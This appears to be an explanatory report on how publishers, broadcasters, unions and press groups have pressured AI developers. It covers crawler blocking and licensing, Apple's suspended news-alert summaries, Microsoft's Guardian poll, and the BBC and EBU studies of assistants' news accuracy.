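# How News Organizations Have Shaped the Deployment of AI

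## How AI products use journalism, and what news organizations can withhold

AI developers, the companies that build AI models or the consumer products that run on them, use large amounts of journalism. They train their models on news articles. Their AI assistants (chatbots and answer engines such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity) look up the news to answer questions, and some phone software summarizes news alerts on the lock screen. Since about 2023, publishers, broadcasters, journalists' unions and press-freedom groups have tried to change how these products handle their work. They have complained, published tests of the products, sued, sold licenses, blocked the developers' software from their websites, lobbied governments and bargained over AI in union contracts.

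The dispute stems from an older exchange in which search engines copied publishers' pages and sent readers in return. Publishers earned money from those readers through subscriptions and advertising. An AI assistant answers in its own words, so fewer people have a reason to click through to the article. A publisher's losses and options depend on whether a product uses an article for training, for grounding, or for summarizing text the user has already received.

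In this example, an invented newspaper called the Eastmere Courier reports on a Tuesday in March that the city council has voted 7 to 4 to close a footbridge until September. Its reporter has obtained an unpublished inspection report describing cracks in two of the supports. The Courier publishes the article on its website and sends an alert to its app users.

### Training

Training uses a large body of text to adjust a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. First, a crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages, fetches the Courier's article. Other software removes the menus and advertisements, and the text joins a dataset of many millions of pages. The model then predicts each next word or word fragment in the dataset, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct continuations more probable. *A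 Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines training by this last step, as any use of a work to "modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model". It is a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, and the group responsible has not agreed on it.

Training on the Courier's article slightly changes a great many numbers in the model, but the finished model contains no file with the article in it. The effect can be stronger for a passage that appears on many websites, and the model may then output that passage almost word for word. This is usually called regurgitation, a term that also covers near-copies of text the model has just received as input. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller body of material. For instance, a developer could fine-tune a model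 on the Courier's archive to improve its answers about local politics.

Someone who asks the model about the footbridge in October gets an answer without a link and probably without the Courier's name. The answer may also be out of date, because the model's training data ended in spring and the bridge has since reopened. The Courier gains no reader and, unless it has a contract with the developer, no money. It also cannot take the article back, since barring the crawler in April affects only datasets that the developer has yet to collect. Whether the developer needed permission is for the courts to decide. In the United States, that depends on fair use, a defense that permits some copying without consent.

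Developers can also get articles indirectly through Common Crawl, a foundation that has copied web pages into a free public archive since 2008. Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that developers have trained major models on this archive. A publisher's articles can therefore end up in a training set even if the publisher blocks every developer's own crawler.

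### Grounding

In grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation, a system fetches documents when a user asks a question and has the model answer from them. Google says that in its search features, the model generates several related queries, the ranking system retrieves current pages from the search index, and the model writes a response from those pages, with links to them. Suppose someone asks an assistant in April whether the Eastmere footbridge is open. The system, having copied the Courier's article into its index, passes some or all of it to the model as input, without changing the model's parameters.

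Bing's *Evolving role of the index* describes how an AI assistant can get facts wrong when it relies on indexed web pages. Indexing software splits pages into chunks, which can lose part of the meaning. If a page reports that a council voted to close a bridge until September, but "until September" falls into a different chunk from the vote, the assistant may report that the closure is permanent. Outdated pages can also cause errors. If a council web page from February still lists the bridge as open, someone using an ordinary results page would see both entries and could compare the dates. The assistant's user sees one synthesized answer and has to open the sources to check it. Microsoft therefore argues that a grounding system should detect such conflicts and decline to answer when it has too little evidence.

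Grounding, unlike training, gives the Courier a link and perhaps a mention by name. Some users will click the link, but many won't because the answer already contains what they wanted. If the answer is wrong, the error appears next to the Courier's name.

Grounding also gives the press more bargaining power than training does. Developers already have last year's articles, but an assistant that answers questions about the news needs new ones every day. Licensing deals, contracts under which a developer pays a publisher to use its content, also seem to be shifting from training toward grounding. Rob Kelly, who tracks these deals, had logged 99 by September 2026 and sees training fading from them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026).

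### Summaries on a phone or a results page

The Courier sends an alert about the footbridge vote to a reader's phone, and ten minutes later it sends another about a cyclist injured on Mill Road. A model on the phone condenses the two into a single line. If that line is "Footbridge closed, cyclist in hospital", a hasty reader will conclude that the accident happened on the bridge. The model used text that the Courier had sent to the phone, so no crawler was involved.

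Apple presents its notification summaries as a way to scan alerts for key details. Readers see a short text attached to the news app's name, so they may well think the newspaper wrote it. Labels can reduce the confusion. In a test version of Apple's iOS 26, 9to5Mac found italic type and the line "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" on summaries of alerts from news apps. The Courier may lose a reader who would have tapped the alert, but the greater loss is control over what appears under its name. The only thing it can do on its own is stop sending alerts, which would cut off its most loyal readers.

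Google's AI Overviews (generated text above the usual search links) and AI Mode (a conversational version of search) rely on grounding, but they affect the publisher much as the phone summary does. The user reaches a page that would have listed the Courier's article anyway, and reads a digest of it first. Keller and Thomson's category of "search" covers links, titles and excerpts that help a user judge a result, and excludes generated summaries.

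### Crawlers, robots.txt and blocking

A website states in a file named robots.txt which crawlers may visit which of its pages. Two lines are enough to turn OpenAI's training crawler away from a whole site:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The IETF published the rules for robots.txt as a standard in 2022. The file works only if the crawler's operator reads it and complies. Google distinguishes crawlers, which scan sites automatically, from fetchers, which typically make a single request on behalf of a user. An operator may treat a fetcher as the user's own browser and disregard robots.txt. The table draws on OpenAI's documentation and on Google's *AI features and your website* as it stood in May 2026.

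| Name in robots.txt | Purpose | Effect of refusing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Training | Signals that OpenAI should not train its foundation models on the site |
| OAI-SearchBot (OpenAI) | Search in ChatGPT | The site drops out of search answers but can still appear as a link |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Opening a page when a user's question calls for it | Perhaps none: OpenAI warns that robots.txt "may not apply" |
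| Google-Extended (Google) | Training and grounding in some Google systems other than Search | Limits both uses in those systems |
| Googlebot (Google) | Google Search, including its AI features | Stops crawling for ordinary search results too |
| CCBot (Common Crawl) | The public archive | Asks Common Crawl to make no further copies |

Much of the anger at Google comes from the restriction in the Googlebot row. In May 2026, a publisher that wanted to stay out of Google's AI features also had to restrict its ordinary search listing, either by barring Googlebot or by limiting the excerpts Google could show. In June, Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announced a separate switch for the AI features. According to the passage that OSnews quoted, sites that use the switch give up any traffic from those features, but Google will not count the choice against them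 in its other search rankings.

On October 30, 2026, several developers backed a common signal for opting out of AI training, which would let a site write one entry in robots.txt instead of one for each company. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, Microsoft will honor the signal from February 1, 2027, Google plans to start early that year, and Anthropic had begun work on it but named no date. OpenAI, in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, promises support "in the coming months" and calls the effort voluntary. The proposal covers only training, but Google will also apply it to grounding in Gemini, and Microsoft is adding a separate preference for grounding.

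*Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports two objections from publishers' advocates. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers that works on technical standards, reads the proposal as permitting training until a site objects. Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive points out that the developers have not promised to stop buying material from third-party scrapers or using Common Crawl. Bannister's objection seems stronger, because a signal to a developer's own crawler doesn't prevent the developer from using copies that someone else has made.

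A publisher can go further and have its server refuse the connection. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 711 reputable news sites, 24.8% of the sample, appeared to block visits made under the name of ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler. This method works against crawlers that identify themselves accurately, but a crawler that presents itself as an ordinary browser is much harder to detect.

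Blocking AI crawlers may also reduce a news site's readership. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that about 75% of top news publishers began blocking AI crawlers in robots.txt from mid-2023 onward. Weekly visits to the large publishers that did so fell by about 7% within six weeks, compared with sites that had not blocked crawlers or had not yet done so. A panel of human web users showed a similar but less precisely estimated drop, so the decline probably includes human readers as well as crawlers. Zhao and Berman suspect that readers forget a newspaper when AI assistants stop naming it, but this is a guess, and assistants sent publishers few readers at the time. The main analysis also ends in May 2024, just before Google introduced AI Overviews.

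### The organizations and their means of pressure

Commercial publishers earn their money from subscriptions, advertising and licenses, and they mostly want money and readers from AI developers. They usually own the copyright in their staff's articles, so they can sue, and they can drop a suit in exchange for a contract. Many sue some AI companies while signing contracts with others. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that News Corp, the owner of the *Wall Street Journal*, has deals with OpenAI and Meta and is suing the browser company Brave. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) notes that some news sites refuse every major AI crawler except that of the developer that pays them. Commercial publishers also compete with one another. If the Courier withholds its footbridge article and a competitor rewrites the story, the assistant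 can cite the competitor, and the Courier loses its link without gaining anything. Exclusive reporting, like the inspection report, is harder to replace.

Public broadcasters such as the BBC depend less on clicks than commercial publishers do, and some hardly at all. Their duty to reach the whole public makes it awkward to withhold their journalism, because a broadcaster that disappears from AI assistants fails the people who get their news there. They worry most about false or distorted news appearing under their name. They can object to that use of their name, and they have the staff to test AI products and the audience to publicize the results.

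Trade associations write legal letters on behalf of many publishers and do much of the lobbying. In June 2026, Digital Content Next, which represents large US publishers, demanded that Common Crawl delete its members' protected articles. The News/Media Alliance has entered more than 900 news sites in Common Crawl's register of objections. However, an association seldom owns the articles, and competition law limits how far rival companies may agree to refuse a customer.

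Journalists' unions represent writers, whose interests differ from their employers'. A licensing deal may satisfy a publisher but bring its reporters nothing. Unions can strike or threaten to strike, and they can bargain for rules on AI in the newsroom. Their contracts bind the publisher, so they affect AI developers only indirectly. Press-freedom groups such as Reporters Without Borders cannot withhold articles or labor, but they can give or refuse public approval and file complaints with regulators.

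All news organizations can use publicity. It is the cheapest way to put pressure on AI companies, and the press has an obvious advantage in using it. But a newspaper that attacks an AI product may be in court against the company that makes it, or negotiating to sell that company its journalism, so readers have reason to discount what it reports.

### How to tell whether pressure changed a product

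The same test applies to each case in the following sections, starting with what changed. A product change is one that users or publishers can observe. The developer may withdraw a feature, change how it works or looks, or add a control, meaning a setting that lets users or publishers refuse something. If a developer pays the Courier and the assistant keeps giving the same answers in the same form, the outcome is "payment only", not a product change, however large the sum. An announced control counts as a promise until people can use it. In some cases, nothing changed.

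The next grade is for the evidence that the pressure caused the change. This evidence is strong when a court or regulator ordered the change, or when the developer gave the complaint as its reason. Even a developer's statement may mislead, since a company may want to appear responsive or to present a concession as its own idea. Evidence from timing alone is weaker. Suppose the Courier complains on March 3 that an assistant has misreported the closure, and on March 20 the assistant begins to show the date of each source. The complaint may have prompted the change, but the developer may equally have planned it since January or copied a competitor. Zhao and Berman could compare dozens of publishers that acted at different times, but no such comparison is possible when one company changes one product. A change that merely follows a complaint therefore gets the middle grade, "timing alone". If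 even the timing does not fit, the grade is "none".

The last part of the test is whether the change lasted. A developer can withdraw a feature during a week of bad headlines and bring it back once people are paying less attention, whether or not the fault has been fixed. It can also keep a control in place but move the activity to another product that the control does not cover. The cutoff for these judgments is early December 2026, so the most recent changes are only weeks old and it is not yet known whether they will last.

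## The complaints over Apple's false news alerts

In December 2024, the BBC complained to Apple that an iPhone feature had put a false headline under the BBC's name. About five weeks later, Apple announced that it would stop summarizing alerts from news apps. The summaries returned in September 2025 with new warnings, and Apple still offered them in late 2026.

### How the summaries produced false headlines

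The summaries are part of Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that reached iPhones in 2024. A model small enough to run on the phone merges an app's alerts into one text, which appears beside the app's logo. Apple (2024) put the model's size at about 3 billion parameters. For each task, the phone loads an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that specializes the model without changing the original ones. Apple had larger models write summaries, filtered out the weaker summaries, and trained its summarization adapters on the rest.

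Before the launch, Apple had human graders score 750 responses for each type of summary. It reported that its model did better overall than a comparable one, but that summaries "occasionally remove important nuance". Losing nuance matters more in a headline than in a long email, because an editor has already cut whatever seemed dispensable. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* points out that the model makes a short text even shorter and cannot open the article for more detail.

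The examples below come from the BBC's first report on the problem, its later article *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*, and a Sky News report that Classic FM (2025) carried.

| News app | What the outlet had reported | Apple's summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York Times | The International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu | "Netanyahu arrested" |
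| BBC News | Luke Littler won a semi-final at the world darts championship | "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship" |
| BBC Sport | Joao Lucas Reis da Silva, a gay Brazilian tennis player, had made an impact on the sport by being open about his sexuality | "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay" |
| Sky News | The minister Jess Phillips said there could be a new inquiry into grooming gangs if victims asked for one | Phillips called for a new inquiry |
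| Telegraph | A supermarket chain backed farmers over inheritance tax, a blow to Prime Minister Keir Starmer | "Starmer backs farmers over inheritance tax raid" |

Most of these errors came from shortening the text. The model omitted the warrant from the Netanyahu story, the semi-final from the Littler story and the condition from Phillips's statement. It also left the supermarket out of the Telegraph's headline and made Starmer the subject of the verb. Combining several stories in one summary made accuracy harder because it left few words for each. The Littler summary gave three to seven words to each of its three stories. Its items on a failed arrest attempt in South Korea and a rise in flu cases were accurate, which probably made the false one more believable.

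The Nadal error is harder to explain. AppleInsider thinks the feature mixed up a story about Reis da Silva with one about Nadal, who is Spanish, but the model may have supplied a more famous name. AppleInsider also describes a summary that took slang literally. A headline said the comedian Nikki Glaser had "killed" as host of the Golden Globes, and the summary said she had died at the ceremony.

The BBC complained about an Apple news summary that read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the suspect in the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts* later showed the summary next to an accurate alert about the "CEO shooting suspect" and an outburst outside court. If that alert was the source, the model had turned a description of the suspect into a new event.

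The BBC could not check these summaries before its readers saw them. Each phone condensed whatever alerts were waiting on it, so two readers seldom got the same text. heise online's *Threat to journalism* noted that this made the errors hard to reproduce. News organizations learned of the errors from screenshots. Users could report a bad summary to Apple, but Apple did not disclose how many did. The case against the summaries rested on a dozen or so examples. Public broadcasters later measured the error rates of AI assistants, but nobody outside Apple seems to have done the same for the notification summaries.

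### From the complaint to the suspension

The Netanyahu summary appeared on November 21, 2024, and a journalist at the investigative outlet ProPublica pointed it out on social media. The *New York Times* declined to comment, and Apple announced no change. Silicon UK's *Journalism Group Calls On Apple To Remove AI Feature* reports that Apple Intelligence reached Britain on December 11. The Mangione headline appeared within days, and the BBC contacted Apple "to raise this concern and fix the problem". Apple declined to comment publicly.

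The following week, Reporters Without Borders (RSF) called on Apple to remove the feature. Silicon Republic's *Reporters Without Borders calls for halt to Apple Intelligence news feature* (2024) quoted Vincent Berthier, the head of RSF's technology and journalism desk, as saying that "facts can't be decided by a roll of the dice". RSF also appealed to the European Union, whose AI Act did not count such summaries among high-risk uses. The appeal was unlikely to help the BBC's readers quickly, since Britain is outside the EU and Apple did not yet officially offer the summaries on iPhones in the EU.

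On Friday, January 3, 2025, the Littler and Nadal summaries appeared within hours of each other. Apple first responded formally the following Monday, saying that Apple Intelligence was still in beta, that the summaries were optional, and that an update "in the coming weeks" would make clearer when Apple's software had written the text. But many users had never chosen the summaries. According to iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone*, turning on Apple Intelligence turns them on automatically for every app allowed to send notifications.

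Apple's offer of a label did not satisfy the critics. Berthier objected that it "just transfers the responsibility to users", who would have to work out whether a headline was true. Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of the *Guardian*, told the BBC that the product was "clearly not ready". Britain's National Union of Journalists (NUJ) demanded the removal of the feature in a statement on January 8, according to MLex's *Apple must remove AI news feature over misinformation, UK journalists’ union says* (2025). Apple said that week that it did not plan to suspend the feature, according to Silicon UK's *Apple Suspends AI-Generated News Notifications After Errors*.

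Sky News then raised its own concerns with Apple. One summary had said that Gisèle Pelicot, the victim in a French mass rape trial, "defended her convictions", but the convictions were the rapists'. When Sky asked for comment on January 14, Apple sent a link to a BBC article containing Apple's earlier promise.

Two days later, Apple released a test version of iOS 18.3 in which summaries for news and entertainment apps were "temporarily unavailable". The Star's *Apple plans to disable AI features summarising news notifications* (2025), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, adds that Apple would put other apps' summaries in italics and warn users that the feature could make mistakes. The BBC said it was pleased that Apple had listened. RSF wanted the feature to stay off "until there is zero risk it will publish inaccurate headlines", according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI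 generated news alerts*.

### The return in iOS 26

Apple restored the news summaries in a July 2025 test version of iOS 26 and released them to all users that September. Miller, in *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*, describes a setup screen that lets users choose which of three categories to include: news and entertainment apps, communication apps, and all other apps. Only the news and entertainment category has a warning, in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." Users can also report a bad summary to Apple from there.

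Unlike summaries of other apps' alerts, summaries of news alerts carry the line about Apple Intelligence described in the previous section. The first time the phone groups alerts from a news app, the phone also prompts the user to keep the summaries or turn them off, according to 9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26*. All of these controls are for readers, not publishers. The BBC had asked Apple not to bring the feature back, according to heise online.

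There is little evidence on accuracy since then. During testing, heise online found the phrase "smell and age intelligence" in a summary of five alerts from Apple's own news app. A month after the public release, 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* was more favorable. Its writer had noticed about one wrong summary a week across all apps in iOS 18 and could not recall any in iOS 26. The writer also looked for public complaints about the new summaries and found none. This is one person's memory, and a label that leads readers to blame Apple could reduce complaints to publishers even if the error rate stayed the same.

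Apple has also changed the underlying models. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a new on-device model about the same size as the first. In June 2026, Apple introduced another generation built with Google, including a 3-billion-parameter model and a 20-billion-parameter one for its most capable devices. Human graders preferred the smaller model's text on 45.6% of prompts and its predecessor's on 23.3%. Those prompts tested general writing and reasoning, and Apple gave no figure for false headlines. The summaries have probably improved, but nobody has shown by how much.

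iOS 27 came out in September 2026, as Christoffel (2026), in *Apple Intelligence has 20+ brand new features in iOS 27*, reported. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for that version still tells owners how to turn on summaries and pick the apps to include. It lists no exception for news.

Apple has therefore not met RSF's condition. It concedes in the red warning that a summary may be wrong and tells readers to verify it, which Berthier said they should not have to do. But Apple could not have met the condition with any language model. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research center for AI, told the BBC in January 2025 that, "apart from human oversight", companies could not guarantee a model would never make things up. Willison (2024), in *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, had likewise called it irresponsible to leave headline summaries to a model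 without human review. Because a person cannot review a summary that a phone composes from one user's private alerts, "zero risk" in practice meant a permanent ban on the feature for news.

### The Guardian's complaint to Microsoft

A similar dispute had ended much faster in October 2023. Microsoft had a license to republish *Guardian* articles on Microsoft Start, its news website and app. The company's software placed an AI-generated poll beside a report on the death of Lilie James, a water polo instructor in Sydney. According to Information Age, readers could choose murder, accident or suicide as what they thought had caused her death. Readers assumed that the *Guardian* had written the poll, and some called for the paper to fire the reporter.

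Axios obtained the letter that Anna Bateson, the chief executive of Guardian Media Group, sent to Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about the poll (*Microsoft launches probe after AI poll on woman's death sparks blowback*, 2023). The poll had appeared even though the *Guardian* had already privately asked Microsoft to keep experimental generative AI away from its journalism. Bateson wanted Microsoft to take public responsibility for the poll, get the paper's approval before using such technology on or alongside its articles, and label AI-generated additions. She also complained that Microsoft had not properly answered a request to discuss payment for the use of journalism in AI.

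The day after the *Guardian* made its demand, Microsoft said that it had "deactivated Microsoft-generated polls for all news articles" and was investigating. The change covered every publisher on the service but applied only to polls. In its statement, Microsoft did not promise to seek approval for other AI features, to label them or to pay.

### What moved Apple

In its public statement on January 16, Apple said only that the summaries would be unavailable while it worked on improvements, and did not cite the complaints as a reason. The BBC called the decision a rare U-turn and thanked Apple for listening, and the NUJ linked the decision to the union's opposition. Both had an interest in crediting the complaints, and the BBC was reporting on a dispute in which it was the main complainant.

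Still, Apple probably did not plan the suspension from the start. On January 6, the company intended to add a label. Ten days later, it gave other apps the clearer styling and withdrew the summaries from news apps. In between, RSF and the NUJ had rejected the label, Sky News had complained, and a *Washington Post* columnist had published another false summary. Something in those ten days probably changed Apple's mind, but the complaints and the new errors came at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

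The earlier weeks offer a little evidence of what made Apple respond. Apple took no visible action when the Netanyahu error circulated online without a public complaint from the *New York Times*. It also didn't respond to the BBC's complaint for more than three weeks, until the first working day after two more false BBC headlines. The complaint seems to have mattered mainly because it turned each later error into a news story about a problem Apple had failed to fix.

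False attribution gave the BBC an unusually strong position. Anyone could compare the BBC's alert with the screenshot, so the BBC did not need to prove copyright infringement or measure an error rate. It also had a clear reason to keep pressing Apple, because readers who believed the false headline would blame the BBC, as Microsoft's readers had blamed the *Guardian*. Apple left the summaries on for emails and texts, although users had reported bizarre results there too. Those errors harmed no publisher's reputation, but they were also less public, so the comparison does not prove that Apple turned off the news summaries because of false attribution.

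Apple also lost little by withdrawing the summaries, because it does not charge for them and kept them for most apps. The mistakes were more damaging. Apple had made Apple Intelligence the center of its iPhone 16 marketing, so every widely shared mistake made the product look bad. Any company in that position might have paused the feature, so Apple's decision is weak evidence of how it would respond to a demand that reduced its revenue.

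By the test in the previous section, there is strong evidence that the BBC's complaint led Apple to promise a label, because Apple made the promise in its reply to the complaint. The evidence that complaints led Apple to suspend the summaries is "timing alone", though the abrupt change of plan makes the timing more persuasive than usual. The evidence is also strong for Microsoft's withdrawal of the polls, because the company gave as its reason the same fault that the *Guardian* had complained about a day earlier. Apple's suspension lasted about eight months, and the label remained after it ended. The label has weakened the publishers' position, because it is harder for the BBC to argue that a false summary damages its reputation when the summary is labelled as Apple's.

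## Public broadcasters' tests of AI assistants and the campaign built on them

The BBC's complaint to Apple rested on a few screenshots, but during the same weeks the broadcaster was gathering more systematic evidence about AI assistants. In December 2024 it put 100 questions about the news to four of them and had its journalists score the answers, and it published the results in February 2025. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, joined the BBC for a much larger study published that October. News organizations then built a campaign on the findings, asking AI developers to follow five principles. No developer seems to have signed up to the principles or credited the studies with a change to its product.

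### The BBC's first study

The BBC tested ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity in English. Its questions were based on topics people had searched for on Google over the previous year, and included "Is vaping bad for you?" and "What caused the Valencia floods?" Each prompt began with a request to use BBC News sources where possible. Forty-five BBC journalists reviewed answers in their areas of expertise without knowing which assistant had written each one. Many were checking how an assistant had used their own articles.

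The reviewers rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, impartiality, separation of opinion from fact, editorialization (comment that the source does not support), context, and treatment of BBC content. They could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The BBC reported that 51% of the answers had at least one significant issue. It said 362 answers were reviewed, although its published scores add up to 323.

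Gemini had significant accuracy problems in 46% of its answers, compared with 31% for Copilot, 28% for Perplexity and 21% for ChatGPT. About one in five answers that cited the BBC got a date, number or other fact wrong. Sixty-two answers contained quotes attributed to BBC articles, and eight of those had a quote that the assistant had altered or that did not appear in the cited article.

Some errors came from old pages. Asked for the latest on Scottish independence, Copilot relied on a BBC live page from 2022 and reported that First Minister Nicola Sturgeon had "recently" launched a new campaign. She had left office in 2023. Other errors are harder to trace. Perplexity dated the disappearance of the broadcaster Michael Mosley to October 30, 2024, but he had died in June. The same answer mentioned a series due to air that October as a posthumous tribute, which suggested the date was wrong.

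### The study in 18 countries

For the second round, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the same four assistants in 14 languages between May 24 and June 10, 2025. All of them asked the same 30 core questions, which were based on their audiences' searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Some added questions about local news. In total, 271 journalists reviewed 2,709 answers to the core questions and 353 to the local ones, again without seeing the assistants' names. They rated accuracy (including quotes), sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, editorialization, and context. Project teams then checked that clear evidence supported each significant issue.

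In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the EBU and BBC reported significant issues in 45% of the core answers, and significant or minor issues in 81%. The table shows the share of answers with significant issues. All rows after the first are calculated from the published counts.

| Type of issue | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% | 45% |
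| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% | 31% |
| General factual accuracy | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| Quotes, in answers that had any | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% | 12% |
| Context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Editorialization, in answers using the broadcaster's content | 4% | 3% | 11% | 7% | 6% |

Gemini did poorly mostly because of its sourcing. It had the lowest rate of significant problems with general factual accuracy, but 42% of its answers gave no link to a specific page, and 54% contained a phrase such as "according to Radio France" with no link or a link to something else. No other assistant made such unsupported attributions in more than 4% of its answers. Copilot did worst on context, which the Swedish broadcaster SVT attributed to its short answers. If misquotations count as factual errors, the overall rate of significant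 inaccuracy was 20%, and the four assistants' rates were within a few points of one another.

Outdated information was again a common fault. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each gave an answer naming Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot's answer included the date of his death. The assistants did better on simple, stable facts. Significant issues other than sourcing appeared in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war.

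### Gemini's answer about Elon Musk

On June 4, 2025, Radio France asked Gemini in French whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, with the usual request to use Radio France's sources. Gemini replied that, according to Radio France, Musk allegedly had. It cited a segment called "Charline Explodes the Facts" and repeated a lewd joke from it about Musk's right arm. The segment was satire, but Gemini did not say so. The link led to a video from the British newspaper the *Telegraph* that contained none of the information. Gemini also changed the wording of another joke that it presented as a direct quote.

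Gemini then cited a Wikipedia page, without a link, for the claim that the gesture was part of Musk's appeals to white supremacist, antisemitic and conspiracist communities. The page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled *Le Monde* article. Gemini's answer presented the claim as fact, and an ordinary reader had little chance of finding out whose view it was. The answer also left out the context needed to understand the dispute, and Radio France's reviewer described it as having "zero context, nothing".

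The answer therefore had problems with sourcing, quotation, opinion and context. It is harder to say whether the main claim was false, because people disagree about what Musk's gesture meant. The worst part for Radio France was that the answer presented a joke as the broadcaster's reporting, much as Apple's summaries had put false headlines under the BBC's name. *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* (Ponsford, 2025) describes a BBC survey of 2,000 people in Britain, in which 35% instinctively agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news.

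### How far to trust the figures

The 45% figure can include accurate answers, because the EBU and BBC counted the lack of any direct link as a significant sourcing issue. The 20% figure for inaccuracy is a better guide to how often the assistants gave wrong information.

The wording of the prompts is a bigger problem. Few people begin a question with "Use Radio France sources", and the EBU and BBC suspect that this request led Gemini to name the broadcaster without using its reporting. If they are right, the request caused part of Gemini's 72%. It suited a test of how assistants handle a broadcaster's journalism, but it makes the results a poorer guide to everyday use.

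The broadcasters also had an interest in the outcome. They compete with assistants for audiences, and in their report they asked regulators to consider making public broadcasters' content easier to find in assistants. Reviewers did not see the assistants' names, so they could not favor one company over another, but they could still judge all four too harshly. Some of their objections reflect the strict impartiality rules of public broadcasting. A BBC reviewer criticized Copilot for calling the safeguards in an assisted dying bill "strict", because opponents of the bill disagreed. The objection is fair by newsroom standards, but many readers would not call the wording a serious error.

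Still, the author of an article is well placed to notice when a summary distorts it, and both reports reproduce enough answers and links for outsiders to check the reviewers' reasoning. It is less certain that the reviewers were consistent. A small test in the first study found only moderate agreement between them, and in the second, the share of answers with significant issues ranged from 26% to 67% depending on the broadcaster. The assistants may have been worse in some languages, or some newsrooms may have been stricter. Neither study had a baseline, since nobody scored human-written summaries or ordinary search results in the same way.

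The questions were harder than much of what people ask assistants, because news changes quickly and often involves disputed claims. But the organizers did not try to trick the assistants. They picked questions that most of the participating broadcasters had covered, without considering difficulty. They also settled on the questions well in advance, which left out many breaking stories and may have made the test lenient in that respect. The study was less comprehensive than its large number of answers suggests, because it had only 30 core questions. A few unusual ones could have shifted the total noticeably.

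The BBC and many of the other broadcasters normally block the assistants' crawlers, but they lifted the blocks for the tests and restored them afterward. The assistants could therefore read the articles, so the blocks cannot explain why they misquoted them, but the broadcasters tested conditions that users don't normally get. City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* reports that a study by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, found the BBC missing from ChatGPT's news sources. OpenAI responded that it respects the decision of publishers "like BBC News" to withhold their content. Neither broadcaster study shows whether ChatGPT's answers are better or worse without the BBC. Permission to use articles does not ensure accuracy, as Columbia Journalism Review's *We compared eight AI search engines. They're all bad at citing news* found for publishers with licensing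 deals.

### Whether the assistants improved

The BBC took part in both rounds, so its results allow a rough comparison. The share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. Significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%, missing context from 22% to 13%, and opinion presented as fact from 12% to 3%. The second round had only 237 BBC answers, so the six-point fall in inaccuracies could be chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the 14-point fall in the overall figure, but the questions had changed and the second form no longer asked about impartiality. The EBU and BBC say they compared only measures common to both rounds, but they still give the earlier figure as the original 51%, so it is unclear whether they recalculated it. The second round used free versions of the assistants, while the first used mostly paid ones, which may have hidden some of the improvement.

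New models probably explain more of the improvement than the BBC's criticism does. Gemini's rate of significant inaccuracies fell from 46% to 25%, and it ran on a new model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the second round. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o both times and became no more accurate. Only one BBC answer lacked a direct link in the second round, down from 25 in the first, most of which were Gemini's. But reviewers still found significant sourcing issues in 47% of Gemini's BBC answers, about the same share as before. Google would presumably have made more progress on sourcing, one of the faults the BBC had stressed, if it had been working through the BBC's findings.

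The assistants had also become less likely to decline a question. Gemini refused 12 of the 100 questions in the first study, most of them naming prominent politicians. In the second, the four assistants together refused 17 of 3,113. The EBU and BBC compare this with tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Chatbots in those tests declined to answer 31% of the time in August 2024 and never in August 2025. NewsGuard linked the change to a rise in false information, because an assistant that always answers will also answer when it has poor evidence.

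In October 2025, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no third round seems to have followed. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 45% figure from 2025. These studies therefore don't show whether error rates fell in 2026.

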